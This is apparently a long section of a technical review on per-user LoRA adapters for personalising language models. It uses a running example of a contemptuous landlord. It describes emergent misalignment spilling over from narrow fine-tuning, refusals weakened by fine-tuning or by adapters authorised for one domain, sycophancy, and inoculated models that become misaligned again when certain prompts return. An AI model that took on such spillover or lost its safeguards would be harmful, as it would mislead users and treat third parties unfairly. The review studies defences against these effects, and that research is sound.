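Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared the two methods directly. They took 19 values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, including power, achievement and concern for others, and trained one LoRA adapter for each on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All users shared these adapters. For each question, the system picked the two relevant values that mattered most to the user and either loaded the matching adapters or named the values in the prompt.

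The test questions were dilemmas in which values conflict. One model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's priorities. Another model scored the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| Method | Match with the user's values | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 3.995 |
| Values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.811 |
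| Value adapters | 0.377 | 3.699 |
| Both | 0.522 | 3.410 |

The prompt and the adapters matched the user's values almost equally well, which makes their side effects easier to compare. Reasoning scores fell by 0.18 with the prompt and by 0.30 with the adapters, so more than half of the adapters' drop also occurred when the model was personalised with a prompt.

Some of the decline may reflect the judge's own preferences. Human raters' scores fell much less than the judge's, from 4.10 for the unpersonalised model to 3.88 for the combined method.

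Poole and Jahanbakhsh also asked people whether naming values in the prompt affected the expression of other values. On a scale from 1 to 6, ratings for the chosen values rose by 0.19, while ratings for irrelevant values barely changed, from 3.23 to 3.24. This is close to a test of behavioural isolation, but it covers only the prompt method and only questions about values. Repeating the test with an adapter loaded and with questions like the one about the rash would come much closer to settling the landlord's case.

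### A five-way test for the landlord's adapter

A provider could run such a test by giving the same prompts to five versions of the assistant:

- *The base model*, with no information about the landlord.
- *The landlord's adapter.*
- *A neutral adapter*, trained on the landlord's texts after someone has rewritten them without the contempt. It should have the same rank and use the same number of examples, of similar length, with the same training settings.
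- *Another user's adapter*, or preferably several, from people who write about similar things but don't share his views.
- *The landlord's profile in the prompt*, with the base model and no adapter. The profile should describe the same views that the adapter learned.

Some of these controls have precedents. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) includes a single adapter trained on all users' data, which a useful personal adapter should outperform. The same kind of baseline can be used when measuring side effects. The comparison with other users follows the method Wigbels and colleagues applied to web pages.

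Rank doesn't limit the size of an adapter's effect, so the provider should also compare the sizes of the full updates, BA multiplied by any scaling factor. Sui and colleagues analyse users' adapters in this form rather than as separate A and B matrices, which is sensible because different pairs of matrices can have the same product.

The prompts should cover several kinds of request:

- *Target prompts:* requests for opinions on immigration. These show whether the adapter and the profile personalise the assistant equally strongly. If they don't, the provider should adjust the profile before comparing side effects.
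- *Tenancy questions:* letters, notices and complaints, in pairs that differ only in the tenant's surname. The provider has to decide in advance which of these count as target prompts.
- *Everyday questions:* the daughter's rash, recipes and travel, chosen at several distances from the training data.
- *Coding requests:* scripts for sorting rental applications, which the provider then runs on invented applicants with different surnames.
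- *Harmful requests* that the base model refuses.
- *Questions with known answers*, in mathematics and general knowledge, to detect a loss of ability.
- *Disputes* in which the landlord is clearly in the wrong, to detect sycophancy.

The provider can take further items from EMERGE, the test that Domingues and colleagues built. One judge should score the answers from all five versions without knowing which version wrote each answer. Because the choice of judge strongly affects misalignment rates, the differences between versions are more reliable than any single rate.

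Comparing the landlord's adapter with the neutral one on prompts outside the target isolates spillover from his views. Both adapters were trained the same way on the same subject, so his contempt is the main difference between them.

Suppose the provider counts needlessly harsh letters to tenants, with these invented results:

| Version | Harsh letters |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2% |
| Neutral adapter | 3% |
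| Other users' adapters | 4% |
| Landlord's profile in the prompt | 7% |
| Landlord's adapter | 10% |

The total spillover is 8 percentage points (10 minus 2). Training an adapter on neutral text accounts for 1 point, which leaves 7 for the landlord's views. The same views in the prompt add 5 points to the base model's rate, so about 2 points come from storing the views in weights instead of stating them in the prompt. This arithmetic assumes the effects are additive, which they may not be, so the provider should treat the split as an estimate.

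The other users' adapters show whether the problem is specific to the landlord. If they had also produced harsh letters 10% of the time, the cause would more likely be something common to personal data or to how the provider trains on it. Removing the landlord's adapter would then leave most of the problem in place.

A sixth version with a neutral profile in the prompt would be useful, because some of the 5 points in the example might come from having any profile there, whatever the landlord's views. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and repeated them under 20 personalisation conditions. They classed 57.8% as showing a general tendency and only 5.5% as depending on a specific profile.

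## Training an adapter to stay narrow

A provider that finds spillover in the landlord's adapter can try to train it differently. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five methods for this. They had in mind companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which is close to the situation of a provider with per-user adapters. They judged each method by four criteria:

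- The model doesn't become misaligned on unrelated questions.
- It still learns the narrow behaviour in the training data, even if that behaviour is bad.
- It still learns harmless tasks.
- Its answers stay coherent.

This criterion requires the model to keep giving bad legal advice, because a method that stops it suppresses whatever the data teaches, not only its spread to other subjects. For personalisation, this is the most important criterion after the first, because the narrow behaviour stands in for what the user asked for.

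### How the five methods work

**A KL penalty.** Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the prediction error on the training text, written L_CE. This method adds a second term:

L = L_CE + λ × KL(adapted model, base model)

The trainer measures the KL divergence on the training examples, and λ sets how much it counts in the loss. With LoRA, this takes little extra memory because the trainer doesn't need a separate copy of the base model. It runs each example once with the adapter on and once with it off, and the second run gives the base model's probabilities.

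**A penalty on activation distance.** This method, called LDIFS, compares the models' internal vectors instead of their outputs:

L = L_CE + λ × ‖x_adapted − x_base‖²

Here x is one long vector that joins the residual-stream vectors from every fifth layer at every token.

In **preventive steering**, the provider first computes a persona vector for a trait such as "evil". It has the model answer the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, averages the activations over each set of answers, and subtracts the helpful average from the evil one. During training, it multiplies this vector by a coefficient α and adds the result to the residual stream at one layer. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, strengthening the trait in the weights reduces the loss little, and training tends to shift the weights away from it. The provider stops adding the vector once training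 ends.

Inoculation prompting gives each training example the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant." The bad answers then fit the instructions, so the optimiser can reduce the error without changing the model's default behaviour much. The provider removes the prompt after training.

The provider adds ordinary requests, paired with good answers, throughout the training data. A model that became malicious on every subject would predict these answers badly, so training preserves the model's general behaviour.

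### Which methods stop the spread

Kaczér and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They used four datasets of 6,000 examples each, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful advice on law, medicine and security, and held back a tenth of each. They then asked each model the eight standard misalignment questions in three formats, along with 30 held-back questions from the dataset it was trained on.

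These are the average rates of misaligned answers over the four datasets, with 5% extra data for the mixing methods:

| Method | 7B, unrelated questions | 7B, own subject | 32B, unrelated questions | 32B, own subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| Activation distance | 18.8% | 36.0% | not reported | not reported |
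| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 31.7% |
| Random general data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 5.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected general data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 40.7% |

A good method for personalisation keeps the trained behaviour about as frequent on its own subject as it is with no defence, but rare on unrelated questions. The mixing methods come closest to this. Preventive steering is best at stopping the spread, but it also removes much of the narrow behaviour. On the larger model, it cut harmful medical answers to medical questions from 64.3% to 3.2%, and harmful legal answers to legal questions from 31.3% to 0.9%. The rate of insecure code fell much less, from 56.7% to 46.3%.

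The activation penalty made almost no difference at any strength tested. Inoculation worked far better on the larger model than on the smaller one.

Mixing does less for coherence. Without a defence, 18.1% of the 7B model's answers to unrelated questions were incoherent. The KL penalty reduced this to 1.3% and steering to 4.1%, but the rate was 18.5% when random general data was mixed in and 13.4% with selected data. Each score comes from a single training run, and the team chose each method's strength using the same tests, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

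### Side effects on harmless tasks

The team also checked whether the defences stop a model from learning something harmless but unfamiliar. Their OpSwap task changes what arithmetic symbols mean. At one level of the task, plus and times swap meanings, so "4 + 2" equals 8.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the 7B model solved between 30% and 38% of the problems at the three levels with changed symbols. With the KL penalty, it solved 0% or 1%, no better than before training. The base model gives the correct answers under the new rules almost no probability, so learning them requires the kind of change that the penalty discourages. None of the other methods had this problem.

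The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it. Kaczér and colleagues therefore leave open how much the penalty would hurt in practice. A user with private abbreviations or unusual work conventions might run into the OpSwap problem.

Preventive steering can also reduce a model's accuracy when it is used during reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a score for each. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school maths this way, and accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence. It fell to 38% when they added the evil vector at the strength used in the main comparison, but still reached 91% with 5% general data. A provider could face the same problem if it trains adapters by scoring the assistant's answers instead of imitating the user's text.

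### Selecting the general data

Some ordinary examples may protect a model better than others. To find them, Kaczér and colleagues compared how well an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned ones predict each candidate answer. The measure is the average error per token, the logarithm of perplexity. The score for an example is

s = (average error of the misaligned models − error of the aligned model) / (error of the aligned model + ε)

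where ε is a small constant that keeps very low errors from dominating the ranking. If the aligned model's error is 1.0 and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model finds unlikely, so training on it should count against misalignment. The misaligned models came from other subjects than the one under test, because a provider won't know in advance what a customer's data contains.

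Many of the top examples were refusals, and training on them made answers to general questions less coherent. The team therefore dropped any answer with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start.

On the 32B model with 5% extra data, selecting examples without this filter left 11.3% of unrelated answers misaligned, over twice the rate with randomly chosen examples. Adding the filter lowered the rate to 4.5%, which was only slightly better than random selection overall and slightly worse for legal and security advice. The benefit of selection was clearer with 50% extra data, when the rate was 0.3% with selected examples and 1.0% with random ones.

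Selecting the examples takes little compute. With three misaligned models, scoring 10,000 candidates takes about 0.7 hours on one A100 graphics processor, compared with about 80 hours for 100 fine-tuning runs of 6,000 examples each. The 0.7 hours excludes training the misaligned models, which would add about 2.4 hours at 0.8 hours per run. A provider would select the examples once per base model and reuse them for all its users, but the extra examples lengthen every user's training run.

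In a simpler variant, the original model writes answers to random general requests. On the 32B model, 5% of this data reduced misalignment to 5.1%, about as much as the selected examples did, and incoherent answers fell to 1.8%, compared with 7.7% for the selected data. This variant may be the better choice for a large base model, since it needs no misaligned models.

### When the unwanted trait is the one the user asked for

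A method that suppresses contempt in general may prevent the spillover by keeping the landlord's adapter from learning his views on immigration.

The KL penalty shows how much this depends on the data. Kaczér and colleagues varied λ on the 7B model:

| λ | Code: unrelated questions | Code: own subject | Legal: unrelated questions | Legal: own subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.0% | 51.6% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
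| 0.03 | 0.5% | 50.2% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 25.7% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

For insecure code, λ = 0.03 removes most of the spread and keeps nearly all of the narrow behaviour. No value in the table does both for legal advice, where the setting that cuts the spread by 88% also removes 60% of the narrow behaviour. The landlord's opinions are conversational prose, like the legal answers, so his provider should expect results closer to those for legal advice.

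Part of the trouble is that the penalty applies to the training examples, where the landlord wants the model to change. The provider could instead compute it on prompts outside the target, which would let the landlord's immigration answers change while keeping other answers close to the base model's. Kaczér and colleagues didn't include this. Mixing the base model's own answers into the training data comes close to it, because training on them also pulls the adapted model's probabilities towards the base model's.

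A penalty that varies from example to example has the same difficulty. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, argue that a fixed KL penalty is either too weak for harmful examples or too strong for harmless ones. They estimate a risk score s between 0 and 1 for each batch and set the weight of the penalty to

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

The ordinary training error gets the remaining weight, 1 − β. The score comes either from another language model that judges the answers or from a simple classifier that uses the model's activations before the model writes anything.

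Ordinary training on 300 harmful examples, repeated 20 times, raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with from 4.1% to 96.9%. Training with the variable penalty raised it only to 5.7%. This is a good result for a provider that wants to reject harmful lessons altogether. But if the classifier rated the landlord's writings as risky, the penalty would be strongest on the examples that express his views, and his adapter would mostly learn other things about him.

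If the inoculation prompt used in training describes the landlord's contempt, the adapter may then express contempt mainly when a similar prompt is present. His immigration questions would need that prompt too, and deciding when to add it is much the same problem as deciding when to switch an adapter on.

General data avoids most of this because it teaches the model what to do elsewhere without changing the target. Its weak spot is questions that are near the training subject but outside it, such as a tenant's complaint, which is close to the landlord's opinions without being a request for them. The comparison tested only questions from the training subject and questions far from it, and the distance account of emergent misalignment predicts the most spillover in between. The provider should therefore include fair answers to tenancy questions in the mix, as well as recipes and travel plans.

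### Pushing against the persona during training

Drake and Eberstadt tried to stop insecure code from strengthening the persona direction they had found in Qwen2.5-32B, using rank-32 adapters.

The inoculation prompt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had asked for. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0%. The insecure share of the model's coherent code also fell, from 27.8% to 9.7%, so inoculation removed much of the narrow habit.

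They also tried persona-orthogonal fine-tuning, which removes the part of the later layers' activations that lies along the persona direction on every forward pass during training, but not afterwards. The rate of misaligned answers was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction instead. The narrow habit fell by a smaller proportion, with 8.0% of the code insecure compared with 10.4% for the random direction. Each result comes from one training run.

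Another intervention, subtracting a fixed multiple of the persona direction throughout training, made misalignment worse. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time without the subtraction and 49.7% with it. These are averages over three runs, and the rate rose by at least 23 percentage points in each. Subtracting random directions of the same length gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%.

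Drake and Eberstadt attribute the difference to the persona's role in learning each task. The persona is a shortcut for learning to write insecure code, and an adapter that can't use it can learn the coding habit another way. But the persona is part of the solution for bad medical advice, so subtracting it makes the training answers harder to produce, and the optimiser strengthens it to compensate. The extra strength remains when the subtraction stops at the end of training.

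Two measurements support this. After full fine-tuning of the 32B model, the slope of the training error along the persona direction was close to zero for insecure code. Its magnitude was 0.106 for sports advice, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice, and their misalignment rates rank in the same order. When the team rebuilt the medical model from only the largest components of its weight change, misalignment rose steadily as they added components, so it was spread over many directions in the weights.

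The experiments don't show that the kind of data caused the difference, because they also differed in model size, training method and intervention. How the provider intervenes may matter just as much. Kaczér and colleagues also trained a 7B Qwen model on bad medical advice, but they *added* an evil vector during training, and misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 19.8% to 0.2%. If the optimiser compensates for the intervention, opposite interventions should produce opposite results, as they did here.

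Compensation could also explain why removing the direction worked better than subtracting a fixed amount of it. Once the whole component is removed, strengthening the persona in those layers can't reduce the training error. If so, removal would also be safer for bad advice, but it was tested on insecure code, not bad advice.

The warning probably applies to the landlord's hostile prose, which resembles bad advice more than insecure code. Subtracting a "contempt direction" as a safeguard while training his adapter could leave the assistant more contemptuous than before.

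### Repairing a finished adapter

A provider can also leave the training alone and edit the adapter afterwards. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, describe a method that needs no further training:

1. Subtract the model's weights before safety training from its weights after it. The main directions of this difference serve as a rough guide to what safety training changed.
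2. Split the adapter's update, BA, into four parts, according to whether each part reads from those directions and whether it writes to them.
3. Keep the part that does both. Multiply each of the others by 1/(1 + r), where r is its energy divided by roughly the energy of the part kept. A part with r = 1 shrinks by half.
4. Convert the result back into two thin matrices of the original rank.

The adapters were trained on 20,000 examples of following detailed instructions, 5% of which had been replaced with unsafe answers. On Llama-3.2-3B, training raised the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse from 2.7% to 60.6%, and the repair lowered it to 1.7%. Training also raised the instruction-following score from 73.6% to 83.0%, but the repair lowered it to 79.2%, a loss of about 40% of the gain. On Gemma-3-4B, the repair was as effective and didn't lower the instruction-following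 score.

SafeLoRA, an older method that projects parts of the adapter onto similar directions, left the rate at 62.1% on Llama but reduced it from 48.9% to 4.0% on Gemma. A provider therefore has to test a repair on its own base model.

Another option is to leave the user's adapter unchanged and load a second adapter for safety beside it. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) trains this safety adapter once per base model, by teaching a deliberately weakened copy of the model to behave like the safe original. For each new task adapter, it adjusts only one number per selected layer, which sets the safety adapter's strength there. Across five models and four tasks, fine-tuning had raised the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 7.7 percentage points. SafeGene lowered it by 11.5 points and barely changed accuracy. With SafeGene, Qwen2.5-7B still responded unsafely to about a third of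 the harmful requests, roughly the same share as before fine-tuning.

Repairs can also have side effects. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) built a small patch from a safe base model and attached it to public fine-tuned versions of that model. They measured refusal of harmful requests, resistance to cyber misuse, unnecessary refusals and general ability. For Llama-3.2-1B, the patch recovered about 55% of the average loss across the four measures. For Qwen3-1.7B, gains in safety came with sharper losses on the measures of unnecessary refusals and general ability.

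These repairs mainly restore the refusal of harmful requests. A request for a letter about a notice period isn't harmful, so a repaired adapter could refuse every harmful request and still write the landlord's tenants a contemptuous letter. The tests also didn't measure whether a personal value survives the repair. CSULoRA, for example, might shrink the parts of the adapter that hold most of the landlord's views on immigration.

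### Why a low result may not last

Suppose the landlord's adapter passes every test in March, and the provider keeps training it on his new messages. By June it may fail some of those tests, even if his views haven't changed.

A narrow change to a model's behavior can be unstable. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that a model needs a smaller change to its weights to become misaligned in general than to become misaligned on one subject only, and that the general misalignment was more stable. A KL penalty can confine an adapter's misalignment to one subject, but the misalignment spread after a little more training without the penalty. A provider that uses a penalty in the first training run therefore has to keep it in every later one.

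When training stops also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained models from four families to write insecure code for 40 steps, saving a copy every five steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding habit before misalignment appeared. Stopping early avoided misalignment in 71% of the affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the habit, and in the remaining runs it kept 75% to 87%.

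That is good news for an adapter that the provider trains once. If the provider keeps training it, an early test can miss the rise, just as it could miss the late loss of refusals in Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues (SafeGene) expect customised models to need repeated repair because each new round of user data can weaken safety again.

Spillover can also return without any more training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) includes models trained on data that led them to identify as Hitler. When tested without a system prompt, models trained with one inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation. The inoculated models' rate rose to 13% under some other prompts. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, these models identified as Hitler 90% of the time.

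Prompts that look harmless can also bring the behaviour back. In a related experiment in the same study, telling the model to behave like a helpful, honest and harmless assistant increased misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt recovers more of the suppressed behaviour when it produces activations closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt, and that similarity between activations predicts this better than similarity between the texts alone. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), even a negated version of the inoculation prompt often brought back the misaligned behaviour.

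The landlord's custom instructions and saved memories are prompts of this kind, and he can change them at any time. The provider should repeat its tests with them in place.

The provider can also test how fragile a good result is by training a copy of the adapter on a few hundred more of the landlord's messages, without the penalty or the general data, and measuring spillover again. If spillover returns quickly, the low result depended on those safeguards, and the provider must apply them at every update. If it doesn't, the adapter can tolerate some training without them, at least on messages like those.

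## Switching an adapter on only where it is wanted

Careful training can make spillover rarer, but the adapter is still active for every answer. A provider can also add a gate, a rule or trained component that controls when the adapter is active and how strongly. The landlord's gate would switch his adapter on when he asks for an opinion on immigration and leave it off when he asks about the rash.

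### Hard and soft gates

A gate multiplies the adapter's contribution by a number g:

h = W0x + g × BAx

A hard gate sets g to exactly 0 or 1. If g is 0 at every adapted matrix and every token, the model's computation is identical to the base model's, whatever the values of A and B. For those requests, the provider only has to show that the adapter was off, rather than measure spillover from the weights.

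A soft gate can set g anywhere from 0 to 1. Many soft gates use a sigmoid function, which approaches 0 but never reaches it, so some of the adapter's effect always remains. This remaining effect may be too small to matter, but the provider has to measure it to find out. Treating every value below some threshold as 0 would turn a soft gate into a hard one.

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for assistants personalised through the prompt. Half of its 1,000 questions needed the user's history, and the other half were factual questions with the same answer for everyone. A small classifier used the model's activations at one layer to estimate the risk that personalisation was distorting the answer. The hard version removed the effect of personalisation at that layer when the risk passed a threshold. The soft version pushed the activations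 towards or away from a "factual" direction, depending on the risk. A mixed version used the soft correction below the threshold and the hard one above it.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with one profile-based method of personalisation:

| Gate | Personal questions correct | Factual questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Soft | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Hard | 37.6% | 80.8% |
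| Mixed | 46.4% | 75.2% |

The soft version barely helped with factual questions. The hard version helped a lot, but it also switched off personalisation on some questions that needed it. It lowered scores on the personal questions by between 1 and 10 percentage points across all 12 combinations of model and personalisation method.

The comparison tests scaling only imperfectly, because the soft version added a separate vector instead of shrinking the personalisation itself. The hard version was also less strict than leaving an adapter unloaded, since it acted at only one layer. But the trade-off would be similar for an adapter. The mixed gate suppressed useful personalisation when Sun and colleagues set the threshold very low. When they set it close to 1, the gate was rarely triggered and the factual errors remained.

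### Activated LoRA

Activated LoRA has a built-in hard gate, since the adapter takes effect only from a chosen point in the text. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (*Activated LoRA*, 2025) developed it at IBM so that a server could switch to an adapter mid-conversation without reprocessing the earlier text.

The adapter switches on at a short string of tokens called the invocation sequence, which the service usually adds after the user's message. The model computes queries, keys and values with the base weights W for every earlier token, and with W + BA from the invocation sequence onwards. In tests on seven models, reusing the base model's cache sped up the adapter's answers two to seven times with 250-token prompts, and more than 20 times for most models with the longest prompts.

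Greenewald and colleagues prove that all the model's internal states before the invocation sequence are identical to the base model's. So if the service never adds the sequence, the entire answer comes from the base model's weights. This containment holds for any adapter, even a badly trained one.

The proof doesn't cover anything after the invocation sequence. After that, the adapter is fully active and could affect legal or medical advice in the same answer. A separate program has to decide when to invoke the adapter, and the containment depends on that program deciding correctly. If the service detects the sequence by searching the text, it also has to ensure that documents the user pastes in can't contain the sequence.

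An Activated LoRA adapter is trained without acting on the prompt. Across seven tasks and four models, its accuracy was on average only 0.6 percentage points below ordinary LoRA's, though it sometimes needed a higher rank to achieve this. The ordinary adapters in Gröger and colleagues' experiment lost most of their effect when they were active only during writing, but they had been trained to act on the prompt as well. None of the Activated LoRA tasks involved a user's values or style, so it is still unclear how well this kind of adapter would personalise an assistant.

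### An adapter triggered by familiar phrases

Hou and Wang (2026), in *When to Adapt*, let the wording of the text open the gate. Their Engram Adapter stores short word sequences from its training data and acts when it finds them again:

1. During training, the adapter takes each sequence of two or three tokens and uses four formulas, called hash functions, to assign it to slots in tables of about 90,000 slots each. It marks those slots as occupied.
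2. In use, it looks up the most recent tokens in the same way. It retrieves stored vectors only if all four slots for a sequence are occupied.
3. It combines these vectors into one and multiplies the result by a learned gate value between 0 and 1, and then by 0.2.
4. It adds this to the residual stream at four of the model's layers.

Step 2 is a hard gate and step 3 is a soft one. If the hash functions behaved like independent random choices and training filled 10,000 slots in each table, a new sequence would hit four occupied slots with probability (10,000/90,007)⁴, or about 0.015%.

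The actual rate was far higher. Hou and Wang trained one adapter to sort news articles by topic and another to answer medical exam questions, then ran each on the other's subject. Between 26% and 28% of tokens activated the adapter. Different subjects share many short phrases, and the errors of the four hash functions tend to coincide because they all take the same tokens as input.

The additions were small, averaging about 0.08% of the length of the residual-stream vector. Even among the tokens that activated the adapter, 95% of the additions were below about 1.2%. Hou and Wang credit the learned gate with much of this, but its average value on those tokens was between 0.64 and 0.69, so it reduced the additions by only about a third. Most of the reduction must have come from elsewhere, such as the fixed factor of 0.2 or the small size of the retrieved vectors.

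Small additions still changed some answers. With the news adapter loaded, the model's answers to medical questions differed from the base model's by 0.088 nats on average. Accuracy barely moved, from 53.65% to 53.60%, but 7.55% of the answers changed, about half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. With the medical adapter loaded, 2.16% of the answers about news changed, mostly for the better. A provider that compared only average accuracy would have missed nearly all of these changes.

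After training on news articles, Qwen3-8B did much better on legal reasoning with the Engram Adapter than with ordinary LoRA. Its average on 12 legal tasks was 71.9% before the training, 72.5% with the Engram Adapter and 44.7% with a rank-64 LoRA adapter. Removing the hard mask from the Engram Adapter lowered the average only to 72.1%, and removing the learned gate lowered it only to 71.9%. So neither seems to be the main reason for the good result, which comes from a single training run. The Engram Adapter may simply change the model less, since it also learned less about news. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, it raised accuracy on news by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

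Hou and Wang prove that the adapter changes nothing before training, when no slots are occupied, but they claim only as an empirical result that it preserves other abilities after training. Matching phrases would also work badly for the landlord. His opinions and his letters to tenants share many phrases, so the adapter would often activate on the letters.

### Gates that read the instruction or the token

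Other systems learn how strongly to apply an adapter in each case. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides an adapter into groups for different kinds of evidence, such as the content of a film poster and its visual style. It turns the user's instruction into one sigmoid value per group and keeps these values fixed for the whole answer. Because a sigmoid never reaches exactly zero, an instruction to ignore visual style can reduce that group's effect but can't remove it completely.

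*Adaptive Utilization of Low-Rank Adaptation via Conditioned Gating* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the adapter separately for every token. The method is meant to improve accuracy, and it did so on mathematics problems. The formula sets no upper or lower limit on the gate values, so the gate can strengthen the adapter on an unrelated prompt as well as weaken it. Someone judging a provider's claim that its adapters are gated should therefore ask what values the gate can take.

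### Adapters for authorised subjects

A provider can also decide who gets an adapter and rely on training to limit where it acts. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this to professionals, such as vaccine researchers, whose legitimate questions a model might refuse. The provider checks a user's credentials and loads an adapter trained to relax refusals in one authorised domain and leave the model's activations unchanged on other prompts. No separate gate switches the adapter off for those prompts, so any containment depends on its training.

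These are the shares of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused:

| Authorised domain | Chemical | Biological | Cyber | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemical | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biological | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cyber | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

Authorising chemistry barely affected general refusals but lowered refusals in biology by 18 percentage points. Authorising cybersecurity lowered general refusals by 14 points, although the general requests concerned subjects such as violence, hate and disinformation. The leakage can therefore extend beyond the most obviously related subject.

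PALETTE also left one domain at a time out of the examples on which the adapter had to change nothing. Refusals in most other domains stayed the same when the missing domain was unrelated to the authorised one, but refusals in related domains fell when the two overlapped, as hate and disinformation do. To find the most useful examples, PALETTE trained the adapter briefly and picked the prompts whose refusals had weakened most. The landlord's provider could in the same way find the tenancy questions whose answers his adapter changes most and add them to its training data.

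### When the gate is wrong

Suppose the landlord's provider uses a hard gate, which opens by mistake on 2% of the prompts outside the target. When it does, 10% of the answers are bad. The overall rate of bad answers from this cause is

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%

Out of 10,000 such prompts, the gate opens wrongly on 200, and the adapter gives bad answers to 20 of those. Without a gate, the same rate across all 10,000 prompts would produce 1,000 bad answers, so the gate would reduce the number by a factor of 50.

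The average can hide a much worse result for some people. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 prompts concern tenants. A classifier that looks for questions about immigration will make most of its mistakes on those 500. If 190 of the 200 wrong openings happen there, 19 of the 500 tenancy answers are bad, or 3.8%. The other 9,500 prompts get only one bad answer, so the overall rate is still 0.2%.

The provider also has to measure the 10% on prompts that open the gate by mistake. A random sample of unrelated prompts would probably give a lower figure, because prompts that wrongly open the gate tend to resemble the adapter's training data. The distance account of emergent misalignment predicts the most harm on those prompts.

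The gate can also fail to open when the landlord asks for an opinion on immigration. He then gets the base model's answer and may complain that the personalisation doesn't work. The provider can lower the threshold, but the gate will then also open more often on his other prompts.

### Requests that mix subjects

A gate that makes one decision per request has no correct setting when only part of the request needs the adapter. The landlord might write, "Draft a notice for my tenant, and tell me what you think of the new immigration bill." The adapter should be on for the notice and off for the opinion, but the gate applies one setting to both.

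The provider could split the request and answer the parts separately. With Activated LoRA, it could keep both parts in a single answer. The base model would first write the notice using only its own weights, and the service would then add the invocation sequence before the opinion. The order matters because an opinion written first would be in the model's context when it wrote the notice.

Splitting by subject doesn't help when a question involves subjects that can't be separated. If the landlord asks whether to renew the lease of a tenant who has just arrived from the country the landlord despises, the question involves both his views on immigration and the tenancy decision.

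### Text the adapter leaves behind

A hard gate removes the adapter's weights from a computation, but text the adapter has already written stays in the conversation. If the landlord asks about immigration and then about the notice period, the base model writes the second answer with the adapter's contemptuous first answer in its context. The server can recompute the cache for that first answer with the base model, as it has to with Activated LoRA, but this changes only the stored keys and values, not the text.

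Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied how earlier answers affect later ones, though without adapters. GPT-5.2 responded to users' messages in 150 real conversations, and another model checked the responses for errors or habits carried over from previous answers. It found them in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%) and in 59 conversations. In an example with a different model, a user asked for code using one data-analysis method and later asked to switch to another. The new code was wrong because it kept a setting from the old method.

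They then replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and generated the flagged responses again. In the three most common categories, all 96 cases disappeared. Some might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway, and unrelated text gives the model nothing relevant to carry over. But the result shows that conversation length wasn't the main cause.

In one response to the unrelated text, GPT-5.2 apologised for the strange content of its "earlier replies", although it hadn't written them. A base model might similarly treat the adapter's answers as its own and continue in the same tone. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether attitudes carry over, so the 14.3% isn't an estimate for the landlord.

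Even a small effect of this kind could matter more than the gate's mistakes. Suppose 30% of the landlord's other prompts follow an answer that his adapter wrote, and the earlier text leads to a bad answer in 2% of those cases. That adds 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate, three times the 0.2 points from the gate opening wrongly. The 30% and 2% are invented, but the provider can measure the real figures. It can generate the first answer with the adapter on, switch the adapter off for the next question, and compare the second answer with one from a conversation that the base model wrote throughout.

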